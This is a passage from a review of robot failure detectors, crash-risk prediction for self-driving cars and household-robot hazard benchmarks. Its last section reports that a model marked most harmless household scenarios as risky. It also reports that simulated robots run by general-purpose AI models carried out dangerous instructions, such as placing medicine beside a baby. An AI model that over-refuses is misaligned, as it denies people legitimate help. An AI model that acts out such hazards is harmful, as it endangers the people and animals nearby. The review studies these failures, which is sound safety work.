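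On real robots, these two signals caught different failures. Seligmann and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. With a robot model called X-VLA, the action signal did better on a block task (0.92 against 0.83) and the activation signal did better on a drawer task (0.90 against 0.83). The combined signals scored 0.86 on the block task and 0.91 on the drawer task, but only 0.63 on a cup task with a different model, π0.5.

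Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use disagreement between several versions of the robot's own model, much as the ensemble in UNISafe does, but without training any extra networks. They make four copies and add small random changes to some of each copy's weights. At every planning step, the original and the four copies each propose an action chunk, and the robot carries out the original's. The score is

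disagreement = variance of the five proposals, averaged over all planned steps and movement dimensions

The method averages this over the last five planning steps. It takes the highest score from each of 50 successful runs and sets the threshold at the second-largest of these, which limits false alarms to 5% as long as conditions stay the same.

Lee and Har tested π0.5 in 6,000 simulated runs with changed object positions, backgrounds or object appearances. Their detector had an average balanced accuracy of 0.76, so the average of its miss rate and false alarm rate was 24%. FIPER's two signals, tested separately, scored 0.71 for the spread of plans and 0.63 for unfamiliarity.

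The ranking changed on a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and then had to pick up a black one. The unfamiliarity signal reached 0.91 and the perturbation method 0.83. An unfamiliar image may be a better sign of failure in one task with one change than it is across many tasks. The test included only 20 failures, so the difference is uncertain.

Lee and Har's method doesn't train on failures, but they needed recorded failures to tune it. They chose the size of the random weight changes for the real robot by comparing settings on 20 successful and 10 failed runs with the green cup. The best setting gave an AUROC of 0.75, while one three times as strong gave 0.40, which is worse than chance.

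### What "unseen" means in each test

The studies use "unseen" for different things, and few of them report miss rates.

| Source and test | Labelled failures in training | What was new | Measure | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, average of four simulated settings | yes | task | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Ma and colleagues, π0 in simulation | yes | task | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Ma and colleagues, OpenVLA in simulation | yes | task | AUROC | 0.51 | 0.50 |
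| Park and colleagues, π0.5 in simulation | yes | task | balanced accuracy | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Park and colleagues, π0.5 on a real robot with cubes | yes | task | balanced accuracy | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Lee and Har, π0.5 in simulation | no | scene or object | balanced accuracy | not reported | 0.76 |
| Lee and Har, π0.5 on a real robot | no | colour of the cup | balanced accuracy | not reported | 0.83 |

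None of these tests holds out a kind of failure, whereas the rover study held out a kind of obstacle. A robot may well fail at a new task in a way the detector saw in training. Ma and colleagues looked through their failed runs and found three recurring patterns: the robot repeated an action that did not work, stopped moving, or made large movements that achieved nothing. Each robot model also tended to fail in a different way: π0 repeated failed grasps, π0-FAST swung the arm about, and OpenVLA froze. A detector that has learned to recognise π0's failed grasps on three tasks will probably be tested on more of them in the other seven. Good results on new tasks are therefore weak evidence that a detector trained on failures can recognise new kinds of failure.

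Every failure is new to a detector trained only on successful runs, so its results depend on how closely the successful runs in the test resemble those in its training data.

### Staged failures and the traces they leave

A detector's score also depends on how the test failures were produced. Natural failures are slow to collect, so many benchmarks use staged ones, made by altering a successful movement, having a person make a mistake on purpose, or pairing a recording of a success with a different instruction. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) argue in *FailBench* that a detector can then score well by recognising traces of the staging. For example, if every staged failure began with a sudden jerk, a detector could learn to detect the jerk rather than the failure. This is another case of the incidental-cue problem, and a test set staged in the same way cannot reveal it.

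FailBench contains 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, and three quarters of its failures happened naturally. The researchers tested how well 13 vision-language models, including five specialist failure detectors, could judge whether a finished attempt had succeeded. The best model overall, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of only 0.77.

A single detector's scores varied widely between sources. Among general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 and Gemma-4-31B from 0.58 to 0.95. One source contains only failures, so its results are miss rates. Gemini missed 60% of these failures and Gemma 27%. RoboFAC-7B, a specialist model, missed none, but only because it labels nearly everything a failure. It did little better than chance on the other sources.

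The scores of Guardian, a specialist model, fit the argument about traces best. Its developers published two of the 14 sources. Guardian scored 0.85, the highest of all 13 models, on the one made by editing successful recordings, and 0.74 on the other, which contains natural failures. Its scores average about 0.60 on the remaining sources that include both successes and failures. A team that tested Guardian only on its developers' data would have greatly overestimated how well it works elsewhere.

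Gemini found staged failures somewhat easier than natural ones. Its scores average roughly 0.74 on the eight sources with natural failures, 0.79 on two with deliberate mistakes and 0.83 on two with failures made after the recording. But its scores on natural failures alone ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, so staging does not explain most of the variation. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute more of it to what must be visible on camera to judge success. The models did well when success depended on whether an object had visibly moved and poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of that kind.

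On this varied test, all five specialists scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, and below the models their developers had built them from. Like the rover's fine-tuned classifiers, they had apparently become better on their own data and worse on everything else. FailBench does not test SAFE, FAIL-Detect or similar detectors, because those need access to the robot's model while it runs.

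### A blind test from the training generator

Shan and colleagues generated hazards on a large scale in simulation to train their detector, Safe-Guard. The detector judges each planned action chunk from the current camera images, the planned movements and a predicted image of the outcome. To make the training data, a program alters successful demonstrations in a simulator, for example by lowering the gripper's target into the table, opening the gripper too early or loosening its hold on an object it is carrying. The simulator runs each altered movement, and fixed rules label it hazardous if they detect an event such as an unintended contact or a fall.

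The main test is a "blind set" of 1,352 short movements, or windows, from the same program, 613 of them hazardous. None of the set's scenes appeared in training. Shan and colleagues also retrained rival detectors, including versions of SAFE and FAIL-Detect, on the same data and tested them all on four tasks absent from the training data. The table's error rates come from one training run per detector, and its balanced accuracies are averages over three runs.

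| Detector | Trained on hazards | Blind set: hazards missed | Blind set: false alarms | Blind set: balanced accuracy | New tasks: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect style | no | 60.8% | 10.8% | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Robot state and planned movements only | yes | 29.7% | 21.0% | 74.4% | 60.6% |
| SAFE style | yes | 21.4% | 15.3% | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | yes | 11.7% | 9.3% | 89.4% | 73.7% |
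| Safe-Guard | yes | 7.5% | 8.1% | 92.1% | 75.9% |

Safe-Guard's results on the blind set are good evidence that it did not simply memorise its training scenes. It missed 46 of the set's 613 hazards, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 10% for its miss rate on hazards from this program. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the windows come from only 319 scenes and are not fully independent.

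The set cannot measure misses on hazards that the program never creates. The program's rules cover collisions, falls, joints pushed to their limits and sharp objects near people or animals. They don't cover spilled liquids or burns, so both are missing from the training and test data. Any mistake in the rules would also appear in both sets of data. If the rules failed to count some dangerous contact as a hazard, Safe-Guard would learn to allow it, and the test would score that as correct.

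The program may also leave traces in the movements it alters. A detector given only the robot's state and planned movements, without images, still reached 74.4% on the blind set. Some of this performance reflects real danger, since a movement aimed below the table surface is dangerous in any scene. Some may come from recognising the program's typical alterations, and the fall to 60.6% on new tasks fits either explanation. Shan and colleagues reduced this problem by labelling windows according to what happened when the robot moved, so an altered movement that caused no harm counts as safe.

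Testing on hazards that nobody staged is a better check. Shan and colleagues had the robot's own model propose 1,600 movements, of which 96 were hazardous when run in the simulator. An earlier version of Safe-Guard missed 26% of these, compared with 16% of the generated hazards in a validation set. On the four new tasks, it missed 37%.

General-purpose models came close to Safe-Guard on new tasks. On a sample of 200 windows from these tasks, 57 of them hazardous, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra missed 14 hazards and the earlier Safe-Guard missed 21, but GPT-6-Astra raised false alarms on 27% of the safe windows, against 9% for Safe-Guard. GPT-6-Astra was given extra help, including the labelling rules, worked examples and Safe-Guard's predicted images, and was far too slow to check every movement of a working robot. On the benchmark closest to Safe-Guard's training data, its balanced accuracy with the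 same help was 15 percentage points lower than Safe-Guard's.

When Safe-Guard could stop the robot, the share of simulated trials with a hazard fell from 27.0% to 10.8% on tasks from its training data and from 29.8% to 17.3% on the new tasks, a smaller but still useful reduction. On a real arm, hazards fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs. The researchers had staged the situations in these runs and adapted Safe-Guard with 258 examples from that robot, so the result does not show how it would handle an accident they had not thought of.

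### Which kind holds up better on new failures

On new tasks, detectors trained on labelled failures have generally done better than detectors trained without them. Park and colleagues tested four detectors that sample several plans and use no failure labels. These detectors had balanced accuracies between 0.49 and 0.73 on unseen simulated tasks. Park and colleagues' own detector scored between 0.71 and 0.89 and beat all four in each of the three simulated settings. In Shan and colleagues' tests, the FAIL-Detect-style score was lowest on both the blind set and the new tasks. However, it trailed the SAFE-style detector by 18 percentage points on the blind set and by only 10 on the new tasks, so part of the benefit of training on hazards was specific to the training tasks.

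In two of the four settings in *SAFE*, however, measures based on repeatedly sampling actions did slightly better on unseen tasks than either version of SAFE.

Some of the published comparisons are also less direct than they look. Ma and colleagues and Park and colleagues both compare their detectors with a modified form of FAIL-Detect's score that uses failed runs as well as successful ones, so its results there do not show what a detector can do without failure data. The researchers who ran these comparisons were also all proposing their own detectors that learn from failures. Neither Lee and Har nor Seligmann and colleagues, who propose detectors trained without failure data, include one trained on labelled failures in their main comparisons.

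There is little evidence on new kinds of failure, and some of it favors detectors trained only on successes. Shan and colleagues left whole families of hazards out of training, but they tested only detectors trained on the remaining families, so their results do not compare the two approaches. When Dura and colleagues compared them, the model trained only on successes did better on the new failure types, but they tested only one pair of models on one dataset.

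The two approaches can also be combined, as in UNISafe. To find out which approach handles new kinds of failure better, researchers would have to leave out whole kinds of natural failure and test both sorts of detector on the same runs. Some of FailBench's sources already record what went wrong in each attempt, but some detectors need the robot model's activations, which videos don't provide. Much of the data would therefore have to come from new runs.

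## Predicting crashes that almost never appear in driving data

A robot arm fails often enough for researchers to record natural failures in a few hundred runs, but cars crash far less often. The average driver in the United States has about 1.9 crashes per million miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Researchers therefore often train and test crash predictors on enriched data, in which dangerous moments are much more common than on the road. Enrichment makes learning and testing far faster, but it inflates the predicted risks and adds only hazards that a simulator or generator can produce.

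### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that self-driving cars are hard to make safe because crashes are rare and driving involves a huge number of variables, including the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. Dangerous combinations of these variables are so sparse that almost every recorded example contains no information about danger.

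Their argument concerns the way neural networks learn. At each training step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples and calculates how changing the network's weights would affect its error on each one (the gradient). It then adjusts the weights according to the average gradient. Suppose a share ρ of the examples are safety-critical, and the gradients from the rest average out to zero. The ordinary examples then add noise to the average without changing its expected value. If individual gradients are about as large on ordinary examples as on critical ones, Liu and Feng prove that

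variance with all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with the ordinary gradients set to zero

When one example in a million is critical, ordinary driving makes the variance at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng point out that the assumption about gradient size fits best at the start of training, when the weights are random. As the network learns to handle ordinary driving, its errors there get smaller, so the factor probably shrinks.

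Removing the ordinary examples reduces the noise but doesn't add critical ones. Under the same assumptions, the number of recorded examples needed for a given relative accuracy grows as 1/ρ² with all the data and as 1/ρ with the ordinary examples removed. When ρ is one in a million, even the second method needs millions of recorded examples.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), a later version of the argument, Liu and Feng note that ordinary driving examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for class imbalance work up to about a thousand to one.

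The critical examples used for training should include near misses as well as crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding situations to which a model assigns a high crash probability. However, a model that underestimates some type of hazard would leave out near misses involving that hazard. Simpler measures are also unreliable. For example, many situations in which two vehicles are less than 1.5 seconds from colliding end safely.

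### How many tests a rare event requires

Merely measuring a small probability takes an enormous number of random tests. If a crash has probability p in each of n independent tests, the observed crash rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. To estimate p to within 10%, an engineer needs

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.1 × p, so n = 384 × (1 − p)/p ≈ 384/p

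Testing must therefore produce about 384 crashes, however rare they are. When p is one in a million, this takes 384 million tests. At the average American driver's crash rate, it takes about 200 million miles of driving. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so measuring that rate takes about 38 billion miles.

The same problem affects tests of a crash predictor. If one situation in a million leads to a crash, it takes about 59 million situations to collect the 59 crashes needed to show a miss rate below 5%.

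### Making simulated danger more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by simulating dangerous events more often and giving each resulting crash less weight:

weight of a drive = its probability in natural traffic ÷ its probability in the enriched simulation

The estimated crash rate is the total weight of the drives that ended in a crash, divided by the number of drives.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and 1% of these cut-ins cause a crash. If nothing else causes crashes, the true crash rate is one per million drives. If a simulator produces cut-ins on one drive in ten, 100,000 simulated drives will include about 100 crashes. Cut-ins are 1,000 times too common in the simulation, so each simulated crash counts as 1/1,000 of a crash. The estimate is therefore about 0.1 crashes per 100,000 drives, or one per million, which matches the true rate.

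Choosing which events to make more common is hard in traffic with many vehicles. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to make that choice. The cars around the test vehicle normally drive as they do in recorded traffic, but the network sets the probability that the most threatening one makes a dangerous manoeuvre.

The network was trained by "dense" learning, which cuts out moments with no apparent risk of an imminent crash and joins the remaining ones together. In a preliminary experiment where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, cutting these moments removed 99.3% of the data. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from all the data, made no progress on the same task.

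On a simulated highway, the test vehicle crashed on 0.000016% of 400-metre drives in natural traffic and on 0.32% in the enriched simulation, about 20,000 times as often. To estimate the natural rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, Feng and colleagues needed 190 million drives in natural traffic, as the sample-size formula predicts, but only about 91,000 in the enriched simulation.

That is 2,100 times fewer drives. This reduction is smaller than the increase in crash frequency because the simulated crashes have unequal weights, so the estimate depends heavily on a few of them. Reaching this precision takes about 30 crashes in natural traffic, but it took about 290 in the enriched simulation.

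The method also worked with a real car that reacted to virtual traffic on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic.

The weighted estimate is correct on average only if the enriched simulation can produce every kind of drive that might end in a crash. As in training, weights cannot make up for missing examples. The weights also correct only for the difference between the enriched simulation and the simulator's own model of natural traffic, and that model may be wrong. For example, Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and vehicle movements but not the weather.

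Li, Cao and colleagues add that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently and so under-represent dangerous combinations. Suppose roads are slippery on 1% of drives and visibility is poor on 1%. If the two are independent, they coincide on one drive in 10,000. But if storms cause both, and half of slippery drives also have poor visibility, they coincide on one drive in 200, or 50 times as often.

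### Removing safe examples in stages

A warning system has to predict a car's crash risk at each moment, not only its overall crash rate. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained such a predictor by removing safe examples in stages. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated two-legged walker, not on cars. Safe examples outnumbered hazards by about 12,600 to 1 for the lander and 15,600 to 1 for the walker.

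In the first stage, a network trains on pairs of one hazard and one safe example and learns to score the hazard higher. The researchers then remove every example that scores below a threshold. For the lander, this reduced the imbalance to about 630 safe examples per hazard.

In the second stage, a more complex classifier learns from all the hazards and from the safe examples that the first stage did not remove. One branch of the classifier trains on equal numbers of hazards and safe examples, the other trains on them in their actual proportions, and the classifier combines what they learn. The third stage adjusts the classifier's last layers with dense reinforcement learning, using only runs that ended in a hazard.

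| After stage | Lander: hazards caught | Lander: safe examples recognised | Walker: hazards caught | Walker: safe examples recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 87.6% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 90.1% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 93.1% | 91.7% |

The final recall is thus 99.2% for the lander and 93.1% for the walker. Bai and colleagues say precision is also high and their predictor outperforms three established methods for imbalanced data, but they show both results only as curves, without giving numbers.

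A rough calculation from the table suggests low precision at these settings. If the test data are as imbalanced as the training data, the lander's predictor raises about 120 false alarms for every hazard it detects, a precision of 0.8%. The walker's predictor raises about 1,400, a precision of 0.07%.

The reported area under the curve for the walker, 0.72, also does not fit the table. A classifier that catches 93% of hazards and recognises 92% of safe examples must have an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.85. The 0.72 figure probably comes from different test examples or a different kind of curve.

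### Turning enriched scores back into probabilities

Bai and colleagues want to predict probabilities, but training on enriched data inflates a classifier's scores. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is hazardous, and engineers keep only one in 9,999 safe examples, so that hazards make up half the training data. The odds implied by the classifier's scores are then 9,999 times too high. The correction is

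real odds = score ÷ (1 − score) × share of safe examples kept

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data. Dividing 9 by 9,999 gives real odds of about 0.0009, so the real risk is about 0.09%.

| Score after balanced training | Real risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't affect a warning system that sets its threshold by rank, as in conformal prediction. The correction matters when a car has to weigh the risk of a crash against the drawbacks of braking.

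Correcting scores for discarded negative examples turns small differences near the top of the scale into large differences in estimated risk. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) compares two similar models trained on such reduced data. Their highest scores were 0.984 and 0.952 before the correction, and 0.649 and 0.373 after it. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out that the correction formula is exact only for a perfect model, and it does not account for a real model's errors.

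Engineers can instead recalibrate the classifier by adjusting its scores to match how often hazards occurred in held-out data with the natural proportion of hazards. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested this on five datasets unrelated to driving, measuring the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Adding artificial positives, made by interpolating between real ones, widened the gap from 0.052 to 0.061, and recalibration reduced it to between 0.021 and 0.025.

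The formula that corrects for discarded examples did not fix the scores of models trained on artificial positives. Liu explains that artificial examples change what the positives look like as well as how common they are. The same is probably true of generated crash scenes, so predictors trained on them would also need recalibration on real data. But if one situation in 10,000 is hazardous, a held-out set of 100,000 situations contains only about ten hazards to recalibrate on.

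### Training on recorded and generated accidents

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 add accidents to the camera images that driving models learn from. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) shows that ordinary driving recordings contain some risky moments, but nearly all of these end safely, so a world model trained on them tends to predict that any dangerous situation will end safely.

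The researchers gave two published world models, Vista and GEM, an image from half a second before each of 100 real crashes and the path the car took. Vista predicted a collision in 9 cases and GEM in 12. In many of the other predictions, the car left the given path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. The simulated car in the safety-filter study escaped the forbidden rectangle in a similar way.

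A new model, trained on 6,194 clips of crashes as well as ordinary driving, predicted 86 of the 100 crashes. On 50 crash-free clips from the same collection of accident videos, it predicted a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for each of the other models. Its training also gave extra weight to nearby road users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos.

The researchers then recorded a van approaching a pedestrian dummy in six trials and used the world models to choose between braking and driving on. After the dummy began to cross, the new model selected braking at all 30 decision points and Vista at nine. Before the dummy began to cross, the new model selected braking too early at three of another 30 points. Neither model controlled the van, which had a human driver.

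Generated scenes can supplement recorded accidents but may not replace them. In *World Model-Based End-to-End Scene Generation for Accident Anticipation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), adding generated dashcam videos to the real data improved a model that predicts accidents, but replacing part of the real data with them made the model worse. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) also reports a measurable benefit from synthetic scenes but says they are still imperfect.

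In *Causal-Entity Reflected Egocentric Traffic Accident Video Synthesis* (2025), an accident predictor trained on accident-free videos and crashes generated from them had higher average precision and warned earlier than one trained on labelled accident videos. But the benefit of generated crashes can depend on the measure. With crashes from another generator, average precision rose from 0.701 to 0.735, while the area under the curve fell from 0.774 to 0.654.

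Generated datasets can also have coverage gaps. *A Modular Zero-Shot Pipeline for Accident Detection, Localization, and Classification* (2026) describes a challenge whose development data consist of 2,211 simulated crash videos, including 794 rear-end collisions but only 66 single-vehicle crashes. The test uses 2,027 real recordings, so a detector that has learned only the simulator's visual quirks should do badly.

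Researchers can also steer a generator toward producing dangerous scenes. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review, warns that this can produce implausible scenes, and that better results on such scenes may not reduce real risk. It also notes that no standard way exists to measure how well generated data cover rare events.

Generated scenes can also train the driving system itself. *CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary recordings into realistic dangerous encounters, each with a safe response to learn from. Training on these encounters cut the collision rate of the driving model SparseDrive from 52.7% to 28.2% on the simulated benchmark NeuroNCAP, but the benefit varied between driving models.

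Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, measured how much scenes generated to exploit one driving model's weaknesses help when training another. Training DiffusionDrive on 50 scenes made to defeat it lowered its collision rate on NeuroNCAP by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training it on scenes made to defeat another model, SparseDrive, lowered the rate by only 6.7 points. Which situations are hazardous therefore depends partly on the system that is driving.

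### How better driving changes the remaining hazards

If hazards depend on the driver, improving the driver can make a safety monitor less effective. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a simulator. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive. A separate monitor used laser measurements and fixed rules to brake before a collision. Although the monitor was not a learned classifier, the share of crashes it prevents can likewise change as the driver improves.

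Each version of the network drove 2,400 simulated trips without the monitor. The researchers then replayed the trips that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The second and fifth versions drove most safely without the monitor.

| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
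|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove better than the second in both conditions, but crashed more often when both used the monitor. Averaged over all four traffic conditions, the fifth version had 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the monitor. An engineer who assumed that the monitor prevented the same share of crashes as it did with the second version would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

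As with the kitchen robot, a change in the mix of hazards can raise the overall miss rate even if the miss rate for each type stays the same. For example, if a monitor misses 10% of hazards from stationary obstacles and 70% of those from crossing vehicles (invented figures), its overall miss rate rises when crossing vehicles replace some of the stationary obstacles.

| | Original driver | Driver avoids most obstacles | Driver also takes more risks at crossings |
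|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle hazards per 1,000 km | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Crossing hazards per 1,000 km | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Crashes with the monitor | 8 + 14 = 22 | 2 + 14 = 16 | 2 + 21 = 23 |
| Monitor's overall miss rate | 22% | 40% | 46% |

When the driver learns to avoid obstacles, the hazards that remain are mostly ones the monitor handles badly, so the miss rate rises even though the car becomes safer. The car becomes less safe only when hazards that the monitor tends to miss grow more common, as in the last column, where the driver causes half as many hazards as before but slightly more crashes occur. Terrosi and colleagues report their results by traffic condition rather than by hazard type, so their experiment fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

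They present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their car was still very unsafe at the end of training, and the monitor's false alarms could not cause accidents in their set-up. A learned monitor could be affected in the same way, since the hazards used to train and calibrate it would come from an earlier version of the driver.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the driver and the monitor together after every update to the driver. Those tests require more driving as the driver improves, because halving the rate of hazards doubles the distance a car must cover to encounter the same number of them.

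## Household robots: hazard data from injury reports and generated scenes

Danger in a home often depends on what an object is and who is nearby, whereas a crash predictor for cars mostly has to assess positions and speeds. A robot makes the same movement whether it puts a jar of jam or a bottle of medicine on a low table, but the medicine is a hazard if a toddler can reach it. Sinha and colleagues call this kind of problem semantic safety. They point out that the harm may come long after the action, so the robot's log could record the placement as a success.

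Because robot logs contain very few examples of rare household hazards, researchers have turned to hospital records, generated images and simulated rooms. The newest general-purpose models recognise most of the hazards from these sources when asked about them, but often still cause the harm when they control a robot.

### Turning hospital records into questions

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) uses the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) as the starting point for its ASIMOV benchmark. About 100 US hospitals with 24-hour emergency departments report some 500,000 injuries to NEISS each year. Each report contains a diagnosis code, some details about the patient and a short description of what happened, such as a 19-year-old grabbing a hot flat iron.

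The researchers used 338,265 injury cases from 2023. They used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate first-person descriptions of the situation before an injury, along with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one question, a school custodian has just mopped the hallway and the students are about to change classes. The model under test must label leaving without putting up warning signs as undesirable or not.

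The image questions began with frames from videos of ordinary homes and offices, filmed by mobile robots and by people wearing cameras. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited it into the frame. The first model then wrote instructions for the new scene. Many of these questions can be answered from the instruction alone, so the researchers made another 59 image questions by hand, with answers that depend on the picture. One is about placing a finger under the object shown.

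On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgments 89.7% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 90.6%. The disagreements, about 10% for each model, include both dangerous actions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it rejected, so this figure is not a miss rate.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a model write safety rules based on the edited images, then added the rules to the prompt. A set of six rules raised accuracy on the injury questions to 94.7% for Gemini and 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Since the rules came from images and the questions from hospital records, this is mild evidence that lessons from generated hazards carry over to real ones. But this set was the best of several, and a set of three rules barely changed Gemini's score and slightly lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

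### Harder questions in ASIMOV-2.0

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built a successor with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 generated images. They tested the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% when picking the most likely injury in a written scenario from four options. The top models scored lower when judging how a proposed action would change the risk (74%) or how severe the likely injury would be after the action (66%).

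The models recognised risks less accurately in videos than in text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. Accuracy is also a poor measure of missed dangers here, because only 94 of the videos show a realistic injury. A model that never reported danger would answer the yes-or-no question about injury risk correctly 67% of the time.

The image test comes closer to measuring a miss rate. The model is given the robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and has to point to objects the robot can handle safely. Every image contains at least one object that breaks a limit, and the models pointed to such an object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Not all of these mistakes would endanger a person, since the largest group of questions concerns the shape and type of the gripper.

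Several people labelled each case, and the researchers dropped cases where the labellers disagreed too much. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes hazards that people find ambiguous, which may be hard for a robot to classify too.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's new robot-reasoning model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind still tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

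### Harms missing from injury records

Injury records include real accidents that few people would think to put on a list of hazards, such as a mother mistakenly giving her ten-year-old a teaspoon of synthetic dye. But NEISS covers only injuries seen in US emergency departments, so it leaves out near misses, injuries treated at home, property damage and harm to pets.

The frequencies in the records can also mislead. For each hazard type,

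number of records = times people meet the hazard × share of those times they get hurt × share of injuries that reach a reporting hospital

In an invented example, people come across plastic on a hot stove 10,000 times and get hurt once, and come across a wet floor 1,000 times and get hurt ten times. If the same share of both injuries reaches a hospital, wet floors appear ten times as often in hospital records, although plastic on a hot stove is ten times as common in homes. People rarely get hurt by the plastic because they know to move it, so the records understate how often a robot that hasn't learned to do this would face the hazard.

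Both versions of ASIMOV rebalance the records across types of injury. Rebalancing gives rare types more weight but adds no information about types missing from the records.

Some harms are missing from injury reports because people seldom cause them. For example, a person who lifts a pan by one end feels it start to turn and tightens their grip, but a robot with a simple clamp may drop it on someone's foot. Jindal and colleagues cover some of these problems in their image test, but they took the robot's limits from a list inspired by industrial robot standards, not from injury records.

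### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) tests household robots on hazards drawn from a British housing safety system, an international guide to child safety and home-insurance surveys. The surveys added property damage, which hospital records lack. The test uses 91 dangerous scenes and 12 harmless ones for comparison, all in a simulator. In one dangerous scene, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. None of the dangerous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse them.

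They first asked twelve general-purpose models whether carrying out each instruction would be risky, then let the same models control a simulated robot arm. All the instructions in the first test were hazardous, so a model's miss rate is the share it did not label risky. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Hazards missed when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused the harm |
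|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.1% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.4% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.3% | 10.6% | 54.2% |

In the remaining runs, the robot neither refused on safety grounds nor caused the harm, often because it could not do the task. Refusals seem to have become more common since 2024, when the most cautious GPT-4 agent in an earlier benchmark rejected only 10% of detailed hazardous tasks, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

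The low miss rates in the first column need some caution because asking about risk is itself a hint. Chang and colleagues also asked the question only for hazardous instructions, so there is no matching false alarm rate. That rate can be high. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *EMBGuard* that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 83.3% of harmless household scenarios as risky.

Poisoning was the hardest category in the simulator. The task was to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. Across all twelve models, the robot refused in 6.7% of these runs and created the dangerous arrangement in 61.1%. The models mentioned the hazard in 7.8%. In one run, Claude Fable 5.2 took care to keep the arm from hitting a baby but overlooked the risk of poisoning when it put medicine beside the baby.

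Reminding the model that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm across all hazards from 37.4% to 30.4% of runs. At least some of the mistakes therefore happen because the model doesn't use knowledge it already has. More pictures of hazards may not fix those mistakes unless the model is also trained to check for danger while it works.

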